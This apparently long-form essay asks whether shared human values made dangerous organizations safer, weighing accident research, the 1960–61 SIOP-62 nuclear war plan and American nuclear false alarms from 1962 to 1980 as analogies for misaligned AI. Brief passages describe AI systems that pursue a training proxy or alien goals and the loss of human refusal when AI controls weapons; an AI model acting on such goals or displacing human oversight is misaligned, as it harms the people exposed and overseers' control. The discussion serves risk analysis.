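# Whether shared human values have protected organizations against catastrophe

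## The claim that shared values make human organizations safer

Organizations that run dangerous technology sometimes come close to disaster, and occasionally suffer one, even though hardly anyone inside them wants it. Sociologists, political scientists and engineers have studied how this happens in nuclear power stations, missile forces, chemical plants and NASA. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence have since used that work as a model for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend. A common objection is that the model leaves out the most important factor, which is that the officers and engineers in those organizations were humans who did not want millions of people to die. An AI might not share that aversion.

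How far the objection holds depends on what the scruple did in practice, and that is mostly a question about history.

### Why accident research serves as a model

Accident research and AI safety both observe that groups within an organization have their own interests. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes this point in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argues that states with nuclear weapons will avoid war because any leader can see how much damage it would do. Sagan replies that a state is a collection of competing groups. The people who operate a weapon have different interests from their commanders, and a single armed service has different interests from the joint staff above it. These parochial interests include budget, promotion, readiness and freedom from blame. Sagan also describes "goal displacement", in which people fix on a narrow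 measure of success and lose sight of the purpose behind it.

AI researchers describe misalignment in much the same terms. In a standard case described in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), developers give a system a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want from it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another who may not act in the first party's interest. A bomber wing that came to care mainly about its readiness score would resemble a model that had learned in training to pursue a high score.

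Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, argues that armed forces cause wars as an unwanted side effect of protecting their organizational interests, which lead them to favor riskier doctrines and deployments. He rejects the old charge that they start wars because their livelihood depends on war.

The comparison between officers and AI models is limited because an officer who wants a bigger budget also wants his children to live, while a model that has learned the wrong goal may have no other goals.

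### The objection and the reply

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, contains a compact version of the objection. Some firms have behaved like psychopaths toward the outside world, Arbital concedes, but "even tobacco companies are still composed entirely of humans who might balk" at turning themselves into paperclips. (The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many of them as possible.) Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

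1. Nearly everyone who works in a human organization holds shared values, that is, broad aims such as not wanting mass death.
2. People with those values will not knowingly follow a parochial interest all the way to a catastrophe, and some of them will refuse or step in when they see one coming.
3. This restraint is a large part of the reason why dangerous human organizations have not yet caused the worst catastrophes within their power.
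4. A misaligned AI could have alien goals, meaning goals it acquired in training that give no weight, or the wrong weight, to what people care about. It would then lack the restraint.
5. Therefore the record of human organizations makes misaligned AI look safer than it is, and accident research is a poor guide to it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that restraint explains the record. Good engineering or luck could also explain the record.

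The Arbital remark also applies more narrowly than it seems to, because people would refuse to be turned into paperclips out of self-preservation, even if they had no benevolence. The remark therefore supports the objection best where a catastrophe would kill the staff and their families along with everyone else, as a nuclear war would. It supports it less well where the harm falls on strangers. Tobacco companies, for example, went on selling cigarettes even though the victims were their own customers.

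The reply starts from the same organizations:

1. The people in several well-documented organizations held shared values.
2. Those organizations still created serious risks of catastrophe, and some of them caused real ones.
3. So shared values did not suffice. Parochial interests, false beliefs and the structure of the organization produced danger in spite of them.
4. The same causes can operate among AI systems, or among people and AI systems working together, whatever goals the AI has.
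5. Therefore the lack of shared values is a less decisive difference between misaligned AI and human organizations than the objection makes it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to human extinction, makes a related argument. An organization can produce a dangerous outcome without malicious people or misaligned AI, because choices that look reasonable to each person making them can combine badly.

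"Less decisive" is a modest claim. If the reply's premises hold, shared values were not enough, but they may still have helped. A nuclear force could blunder into a crisis despite its officers' decency, and then get out of it because one of them refused to fire. Both arguments would then be partly right. The reply also implies that good values in an AI may not be enough to make it safe, since decent people in an ordinary bureaucracy can come near to killing millions.

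### What shared values can reach

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from failing to distinguish values, beliefs and interests. Values are what people ultimately want. Beliefs are what they think is true, including how dangerous they think a machine is. Interests, as used here, are what their position at work rewards. A person with admirable values can still do great harm because of a false belief or a strong interest.

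*Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, recounts a Gulf War case in which a false belief contributed to catastrophe. A Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had already written a patch, but they gave it no priority because they doubted that any crew would run the computer for so long without a reboot. They presumably wanted the soldiers to live, and kinder specialists would have made the same mistake. Talking to a Patriot crew might have corrected their belief about how long the computers ran.

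Interests work differently, since the person may see the harm clearly. *Multinational corporations as optimizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most people in a company may value things other than profit, but the company pays them to help it make money.

The distinction matters because alien goals would replace only the values, not the other two causes. If a false belief caused the damage, almost any set of values would have led to the same result, which supports the reply. Cases in which people understood the danger and stopped, despite having every career reason to go along, support the objection.

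Shared values could protect against disaster in four ways. The most basic is aim, which means that nobody sets out to cause a disaster. Prevention means that people decline to create the danger, for instance by refusing to build a weapon that could go off by accident. Interruption means that someone stops a disaster in time once it has begun. Correction means that people repair the cause afterwards so that the same thing does not happen again.

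Shared values alone are enough for aim. Prevention also requires foresight and usually the authority to refuse something colleagues want. Correction requires an honest inquiry and someone willing to pay for the repair.

Interruption is the most demanding safeguard, because a person has to notice what is happening, understand it, and have both the time and the power to act. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) discusses the well-known example of American aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. The rule works because calling off a landing at sea is almost always safe. At a busy airport, acting on the same good intention can be dangerous. Pilots who broke off a landing without a view of the whole airfield have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

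Interruption is also the protection people most fear losing to automation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, count soldiers' and police officers' ability to refuse orders among the things that keep a state tied to human values. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems controlling dangerous weapons could allow such disobedience.

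### Two theories of accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The theory holds that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine and get past the safeguards. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot readily understand. It is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow calls the resulting accident normal because it belongs to the nature of the system, however rarely it happens. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* recounts that four failures coincided at Three Mile Island, any one of which the staff could have handled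 easily. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made things worse by following their training, and over half the core melted. In the purest case of such an accident, Perrow writes, "no one did anything seriously wrong". Shared values could do little to prevent an accident of that kind, because nobody involved chooses between safety and something else.

Perrow keeps the category small, however. He excludes the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, because in each of them people made large and avoidable mistakes. He uses people's interests to explain why avoidable accidents happen even in very dangerous systems. Organizations face pressure for output, investigators may have a stake in blaming the operators, and firms can leave the public to bear the losses. Sagan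 gave group interests a larger part in the theory when he applied it to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*.

High reliability theory is more hopeful than Perrow's rival theory. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organizations that do hazardous work and have long records of safety, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found that these organizations shared leaders who put a high priority on safety, backups for both equipment and people, front-line staff with the authority to act, constant training, and a habit of learning from small failures. According to Sagan's summary, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), these researchers think that good design and management can make up for "well-known human frailties". The theory fits the claim that shared values make organizations safer better than Perrow's does, because it allows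 what people care about to make a difference. But the value it relies on is an active priority for safety, which leaders have to build into training and command, and which is far less common and demands much more than not wanting mass death.

Leveson and colleagues, who approach the subject as engineers, criticize both sides. Perrow's scheme puts nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet in more than sixty years none had detonated by accident. The high reliability researchers chose organizations for their good safety records, so their studies cannot show which practices produced those records. They also chose organizations where safety rarely conflicted with other goals. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, can cancel flying in bad weather and lose almost nothing. At NASA, by contrast, safety competed with the schedule. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, shuttle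 employees received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for finishing the International Space Station, while management kept declaring that safety came first.

Writers on AI have since used both theories. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports Maas's 2018 argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque and interact quickly, and because their designers are racing one another and have goals besides safety. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on the rival theory to argue that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must together function as a high reliability organization.

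### What would count as a test

A fair test of the claim that shared values make human organizations safer would need two copies of the same organization, one staffed by ordinary people and the other by people with the same skills, beliefs and incentives but no objection to mass death. Both would operate the same missiles under the same pressures for several decades, and the test would compare the number of disasters at each.

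History offers no direct test of whether shared human values make organizations safer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they depend on human labor and thought at every level, an effect that is hard to appreciate because "we have never seen its absence". Even the regimes that carried out genocides needed people to run them. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), which kept the values of AI agents fixed and changed the organization around them. A study of that design can show what an organization does to good values, but not what happens when those values are missing.

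The remaining evidence is in the details of each case. These include whether anyone considered the danger at the time, what reasons they gave for their actions, and whether a person's refusal, a safety device, or chance ended the danger. If someone refused, it also matters whether a colleague who cared nothing for strangers, but wanted to stay alive and keep his job, would have done the same. The answers settle only part of the question, and which part differs from case to case.

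The evidence also varies in strength. A catastrophe such as the Holocaust proves that the protections failed, but it is little evidence of how often they hold elsewhere. Perrow notes that hundreds of chemical plants with the potential for a disaster like Bhopal ran for decades, and only one such disaster happened. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the other conditions at Bhopal had been present. Often only the wind or the hour of the day spared the people nearby.

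Near misses, events that could have led to a catastrophe but did not, are harder to interpret. Leveson and colleagues observe that one could take Sagan's collection of nuclear close calls as proof of either astonishing luck or a robust system. Someone's conscience may also have prevented a catastrophe, and only the details of an incident can show which explanation is right.

A laboratory analogue recreates one feature of a dangerous situation under controlled conditions. Stanley Milgram did this in the 1960s with volunteers who believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. Experiments allow comparisons that are impossible with historical events, but nobody dies in them, and people may behave differently when lives are at risk. The historical record is biased in another way. A full nuclear war would leave few people to study it, so the incidents researchers can study are the ones in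 which something prevented it.

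## The first American plan for all-out nuclear war, 1960–61

In December 1960 the leaders of the American armed forces approved the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), a plan for general nuclear war that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. It is a good test of whether shared human values prevent catastrophe, because the officers who wrote it worked on it for several months, with no attack under way, and had time to decline to create the danger.

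The plan is still secret. Much of what the public knows about it comes from the National Security Archive, a private research group at George Washington University that gets official records declassified. In *The Creation of SIOP-62*, Burr (2018) repeats the historian David Rosenberg's verdict that the plan was a technical triumph and also "an American Schlieffen Plan", a reference to the inflexible plan with which Germany went to war in 1914.

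### How the rules multiplied the weapons

Until 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the air force's long-range bombers and missiles, planned its own nuclear strikes. So did the regional commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific, often against the same targets. President Eisenhower settled the main principles of a joint plan that February, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy. The plan would cover an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets, with at least a 75 percent chance of getting a weapon to each. The job of drawing it up went to General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, and a new planning staff at his headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska.

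The staff cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. They grouped installations that stood close together into "target islands" that one aiming point could cover, which left 1,060 aiming points. They ranked military sites on one points scale and cities and industry on another. The two scales turned out to be incompatible, so the staff made up a third to merge them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, wrote that December in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that the third scale had "no real mathematical validity".

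One rule that increased the number of weapons set the required "assurance", the probability that at least one weapon would reach its release point. Suppose each bomber or missile has an even chance of getting through. The chance that all *n* weapons fail is then (1/2)ⁿ, so one weapon gives an assurance of 50 percent, two give 75, three about 88 and five about 97. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) reports that Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75 percent, but the planners averaged 85. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the Archive's blog, Unredacted, gives a figure of 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the United States. Burke complained that the planners were on "the flat part of the curve", where each extra weapon adds little assurance.

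They also had to meet damage criteria, under which a city the size of Nagasaki needed three 80-kiloton weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004). In 1945 one bomb of about 22 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki. Burke wanted targets "really destroyed once instead of several times", and he noticed that even "moderate" damage looked pretty severe in the photographs.

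Finally, the planners assigned a target to every weapon the commanders had committed, including weapons due to enter service while the plan was in force, and kept none in reserve. A bigger arsenal therefore allowed a longer target list, and Burke saw that a longer list would in turn help justify buying more weapons.

SAC stood to gain most from this, and SAC officers did most of the planning. A navy paper of 1960, reprinted as Blackburn (2009), counts 146 staff members from the air force, 41 from the navy, 10 from the army and 3 from the marines, with an air force officer heading every division. Admiral Roy Johnson, who later served as Power's deputy on the staff, said that SAC's people were never satisfied to kill once, because overkill "built up the prestige of SAC" and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson belonged to a rival service, which is a reason to discount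 his account of their motives somewhat, but the officers who applied the rules still had a parochial interest in the result.

### How many people it would have killed

With enough warning, the full force would have carried 3,267 weapons on 2,244 bombers, missiles and other delivery systems. The alert force, which could launch at once, carried 1,685 weapons.

| Estimated deaths | Where, and from which attack | What the figure rests on |
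|---|---|---|
| 175 million | Soviet Union and China, alert force | Fred Kaplan's research in Burke's papers, as Burr reports it |
| 285 million, with 40 million more injured | Full force | The same research |
| 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese, 2.6 million Poles | Full force | The Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961 on Berlin, which Unredacted describes |
| 275 million at first, 325 million after six months | Soviet Union and China | Daniel Ellsberg's memory of a graph |
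| About 600 million | All countries | Ellsberg's memory of a second paper |

Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a 30-year-old consultant to the Defense Department in the spring of 1961. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), he recalls drafting a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name, asking how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Air force planners had told him that nobody had worked it out, and he hoped to embarrass the Chiefs. They answered promptly with a graph. He then asked about the rest of the world, and about a week later they sent a table. It added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million in Western Europe if the wind blew that way, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and India. None of these figures included deaths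 from Soviet retaliation.

Ellsberg's figure for the Soviet Union and China is close to the one Kaplan took from Burke's files, although the Berlin report's is well below both. His estimate of deaths elsewhere depends much more on his memory. Jacobsen (2024), in *America's Nuclear War Plan in the 1960s Was Utter Madness*, also arrives at 600 million, but by adding 275 million immediate deaths to 325 million later ones. In Ellsberg's account, both numbers are points on the same rising line, so her sum is doubtful as independent support for his total. The lowest full-force estimate is still over 200 million.

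### Why the planners left out fire

All these estimates are probably too low, because the planners counted blast and fallout but ignored fire. The Stanford scholar Lynn Eden says a nuclear firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage" (quoted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*), which means it would cover four to 25 times the area. Ellsberg thinks a realistic count would have reached a billion deaths or more.

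Eden's *Whole World on Fire* traces the omission to the air force's doctrine of precision bombing. Planners wanted to destroy particular installations, so they asked what blast would do to them. They became very good at predicting blast but learned much less about fire, and expert communities outside the military reinforced the gap. Eden calls this kind of inherited approach to posing problems an organizational frame. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), she writes that she found no sign that the planners avoided the subject because they found fire too horrible or feared the public would.

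She also describes a later briefing on the war plan where someone in the audience asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and went on with his slides.

Specialists have disagreed about whether mass fires can be predicted. *Physics Today*'s review of *Whole World on Fire* argues that nobody had reliable methods for calculating them before the 1980s, and that there was no conspiracy to hide them. Eden acknowledges the disagreement but sides with the physicists who think such fires are predictable, and her explanation doesn't depend on a conspiracy. But a planner who leaves out an effect because it is uncertain has in practice set it to zero. Leaving out fire damage made the plan look less deadly than it was. It also made each weapon look less destructive, so the planners thought they needed more of them.

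### The people who objected

Eisenhower later reportedly said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He had sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha in early November to examine how the staff was making it. Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the much-advertised computer calculations mattered little, since the planners redid important steps by judgment. He worried that the same procedures, applied later to a smaller force, would produce "evidence" that the country needed more weapons. He nevertheless called the plan "the best that could be expected under the circumstances" and recommended putting it into effect. He wrote that the staff was following orders that went back to a decision by Eisenhower.

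Parts of the memo remain classified and may contain stronger criticism. But even the visit arose partly from rivalry between the services. George Rathjens, who went with Kistiakowsky, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (1986) that, as he understood it, the navy had instigated the visit because it feared the plan would strengthen its rival, the air force.

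General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, made the plainest moral objection. The plan called for nuclear strikes on China whether or not China had entered the war. John Rubel, a defense official, described the scene in a 2008 memoir that Jacobsen quotes. At a meeting in Omaha, the service chiefs took turns congratulating the planners. Shoup then said that a plan that murdered 300 million Chinese, when it might not even be their war, was not a good plan. "That is not the American way," he added. Nobody moved or supported him, and Rubel kept quiet too.

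Rubel wrote this nearly half a century later. In Jacobsen's retelling, Robert McNamara, the incoming secretary of defense, is at the meeting, but Burke's memo describes McNamara's predecessor, Thomas Gates, asking many of the questions. The figure of 300 million Chinese deaths is also almost three times the figure in the Berlin report. The substance of Shoup's protest has better support, because documents in the Archive's collection record his concern that the plan used "a single list of Sino-Soviet countries" and did not distinguish those at war with the United States from those that weren't.

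Shoup's objection depended on caring about strangers, but someone indifferent to Russian and Chinese lives could have made most of Burke's complaints, such as those about wasted weapons, air force control of the staff, and fallout drifting over American troops. If Rubel's memory is right, Burke praised the planners in the meeting and then sent his own officers ten pages of criticism. Some of the other critics did mention the victims, warning that weapons that missed their targets would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

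The plan already reflected humane concern in one respect. In their policy, the Joint Chiefs told the planners to limit harm to people in the Soviet satellites, whom the Chiefs assumed to be potentially friendly and "not responsible for the acts of their governments". The planners rearranged weapons several times to reduce fallout at selected points. They still exceeded the Chiefs' own radiation limits, according to the declassified history of the plan that Burr published, and the Chiefs later estimated that the attack would have killed 2.6 million Poles. The plan might have been worse without even this limited concern.

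### What the objections changed

The objections did not change SIOP-62. Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved it on December 2, 1960, the second day of the Omaha meeting, based on Power's presentation. According to Burke, the participants had not studied the plan, and the target list was not yet available. The plan took effect in April 1961. Power was unimpressed by the critics and decided to keep following the existing guidance.

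McNamara, who took over the Defense Department under Kennedy, was appalled by the plan and pressed for alternatives that would spare cities. The Joint Chiefs resisted. They told Kennedy in September 1961 that the plan had 14 options, but these differed mainly in how much time the forces had to get ready. The Chiefs conceded that a president could order the forces not to attack cities, but they warned of "grave risks", since they had designed the plan to be carried out as a whole. They also doubted that sparing cities would help much, because fallout from attacks on military targets would still kill many millions.

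The next version, SIOP-63, took effect on August 1, 1962, 20 months after the Omaha meeting. It had five main attack options, and a president could now strike nuclear forces, or military targets generally, while avoiding cities. If he chose to attack cities, the guidance set the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese ones as targets and required the attack to badly damage 70 percent of their floor space. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. One insider later called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". Smaller options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

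The change came partly because the planned slaughter revolted McNamara, who as secretary of defense had the power to act on his revulsion. It also served American interests, since he hoped that sparing Soviet cities would give the Soviets a reason to spare American ones.

### The case for the planners

Ellsberg knew many of the planners and drank beer with some of the colonels in the evenings. He describes them as "ordinary Americans, capable, conscientious and patriotic". Their declared aim was to make war so terrible for the Soviet Union that it would never attack the United States or invade Western Europe with conventional forces. SAC's official motto was "Peace Is Our Profession", and many of its officers presumably meant it. Ellsberg also accepted the logic of deterrence, although the scale of the plan horrified him.

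The planners' beliefs about the enemy made the logic more compelling. In *Daniel Ellsberg*, a Truthdig interview, Ellsberg recalls that people at SAC headquarters told him in August 1961 that Power thought the Soviets had 1,000 intercontinental missiles, when estimates at the CIA and the State Department ran from about 120 to 160. A general who believed that and wanted Americans to live had a reason to aim many weapons at Soviet bases. The Chiefs also used deterrence to argue against reform. Their chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* that a policy of limited strikes and pauses for negotiation would "undermine the credibility of our deterrent".

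So the plan combined a value that nearly everyone shares, the wish to avoid a nuclear war, with a belief about how to avoid one. That belief may have been broadly right, since no such war followed, but it doesn't explain the plan's form very well. The Soviets could hardly be deterred by details they didn't know, such as the third bomb on a medium-sized city, and the automatic attack on China threatened people who might not have been involved in the conflict.

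The option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming was also hard to reconcile with deterrence. By the Chiefs' own estimate, such a strike would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces, leaving plenty for retaliation. Former Soviet generals later told interviewers that they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis and for years had thought they needed a preemptive option of their own. Each side's precaution gave the other a reason to attack early on a mistaken warning. Deterrence also could not prevent an American launch caused by a false alarm, a garbled message or an unauthorized act. In January 1961 Ellsberg had told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that any of these might set off the American forces.

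## Nuclear accidents and false alarms in the American forces, 1962–1980

American forces later had many accidents and false alarms of the kind Ellsberg had described to Bundy, and none of them started a war. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan worked out how close some of them came and used them to compare Perrow's normal accident theory with high reliability theory. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, reports that Sagan found strong evidence for both theories but sided with Perrow because the organizations had actively resisted learning from their own mistakes.

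Hardly anyone in these forces wanted a nuclear war, so the incidents mainly test prevention, interruption and correction.

### Four days in October 1962

The missile crisis began when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On October 22 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness for war. Serious mishaps followed on four successive days.

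On October 25 a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and sounded an alarm, which alerted other bases in the region. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, signaling that nuclear war had begun. Pilots started their nuclear-armed interceptors (fighters for shooting down bombers) and were heading down the runway when an officer drove out and stopped them. The interceptors couldn't have reached the Soviet Union, so the more likely harm was a nuclear explosion over North America, caused by a crash or by a pilot mistaking an American bomber for a Soviet one.

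The next day, at four in the morning, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an unarmed Atlas intercontinental missile on a previously scheduled test flight. Vandenberg was a test site, but SAC had taken control of it days earlier and fitted nine other missiles there with nuclear warheads, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists*. The staff went ahead with the test without further orders from Washington, which did not know about the launch, Sagan writes in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Luckily, the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in orbit yet. Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk post, can't tell whether the base commander failed to connect the test with the Cuban crisis or wanted to send the Kremlin a message. The first is more likely, since the air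 force had approved the flight in advance. Political leaders could hardly learn from a launch they hadn't noticed, and Sagan was the first to bring it to light, three decades later.

On October 27 Captain Charles Maultsby, who was flying a U-2 spy plane from Alaska to collect radioactive samples from Soviet nuclear tests, got lost and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off after him. In Katzenstein's account, they held their fire at the last moment, when Maultsby corrected his course. American interceptors, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert, took off from Alaska to escort him home. Each had a single pilot, and Sagan judged that the pilot's discipline was the only control left on the weapons. The Soviet and American fighters never met. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

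On October 28 radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent, that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. The operators had been running a test tape of a Cuban launch when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* adds that the radars that should have cross-checked the report weren't working. The office that normally warned of passing satellites had other duties because of the crisis. NORAD alerted its whole command, but before anyone took further action it learned that nothing had exploded at the expected time.

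Nobody in the American forces had to choose between orders and conscience in any of these incidents. The officer in Wisconsin knew the alarm was false, and a man who cared only about his own career would also have driven onto the runway. Inattention and confusion caused most of what happened, and parochial interests mattered less than one might expect from Sagan's larger argument. The Vandenberg staff, for example, kept to a test schedule, and Maultsby got lost.

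### The bombers over Thule

The Strategic Air Command feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so through much of the 1960s it kept some of them in the air around the clock with nuclear weapons aboard. One regularly circled over Thule, in northwestern Greenland, the site of a large radar for detecting Soviet missiles.

The bomber proved useful on November 24, 1961. SAC headquarters lost contact with the Thule radar, and when an officer tried to telephone NORAD, that line was dead as well. It seemed unlikely that both would fail at once unless an attack had begun, so SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for takeoff. The crew of the bomber over Thule then contacted the radar station and confirmed that it was still there. A single AT&T switch in Colorado had caused both failures. AT&T had assured the government that the lines had backups, but it hadn't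 provided them.

Sagan pointed out that the bomber, which was meant to help SAC recognize false alarms, could also have caused a very convincing one. If it had crashed on the base and its bombs had gone off, SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, and would have had evidence of a nuclear explosion at the place where it expected an attack to begin.

In January 1968, the co-pilot of a B-52 over Thule turned the cabin heater to maximum, and a fire broke out in the lower cabin. Within minutes the plane had lost all electric power. Six of the crew ejected safely and a seventh died. The empty plane passed over the base and hit the ice seven miles away at more than 500 miles per hour. The conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bombs' design probably prevented one, and it was luck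 that the plane missed the base.

SAC ended the airborne alert the next day.

### False attacks on the warning screens

By the late 1970s the United States relied on two independent signs of a missile attack. Satellites detected the heat of the rocket engines, and a few minutes later ground radars tracked the missiles. NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the data and sent the result to SAC and to the command centers serving the Pentagon. If something looked wrong, duty officers held a telephone conference, and if it still looked wrong, they held a second kind with more senior people. A third kind would have included the president.

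Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted these conference calls for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). From January 1979 to June 1980, there were 147 first-level conferences about detections that might have threatened North America and four second-level conferences, and no one had ever called a third-level conference.

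One of the four came on November 9, 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without President Carter aboard. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and said that 250 Soviet missiles were on the way. In a second call he raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) takes this story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski.

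According to Gates, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. There is no reason to think he was indifferent to mass death, but his values, combined with a false belief about the missiles, led him toward retaliation until new information changed his mind.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon doubted the warning much sooner. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, says that they noticed anomalies within a minute and that a conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight.) Brown also assured Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but this is doubtful. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* says that missile and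 submarine bases did so automatically, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bombers prepared for takeoff.

NORAD never established that someone had loaded the wrong tape, though newspapers reported it and many accounts still do. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it.

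In March 1980 the system worked much better. The Soviet Union launched missiles from a submarine in an exercise, and one missile's possible paths at first seemed to include Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a conference and ended it five minutes later, when they had worked out that the missiles would land in Soviet territory. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the call had been prudent and the procedures had worked well.

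Then, on June 3, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines and telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Over the next few minutes the numbers changed at random and differed between command posts, and the staff at all of them soon concluded that the data were false. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a second-level conference, mainly to close the matter in an orderly way. But under standing procedures such a conference also triggered the launch of the Pacific commander's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

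A fault in a safety device caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens stayed blank because they got their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

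Engineers then changed the software to catch the error if it happened again. On June 6 NORAD ran the system as it had been running on June 3, to see if the fault would come back. It did, but the new software failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

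### Readiness, autonomy and blame

Sagan doesn't think the people who ran these forces were incompetent. Political leaders wanted the forces always to be able to destroy a huge range of targets at a moment's notice, and never to have a serious accident or an unauthorized launch. In a passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that they were asking for the impossible. Steps that make a weapon quicker to fire also tend to make it easier to fire by mistake.

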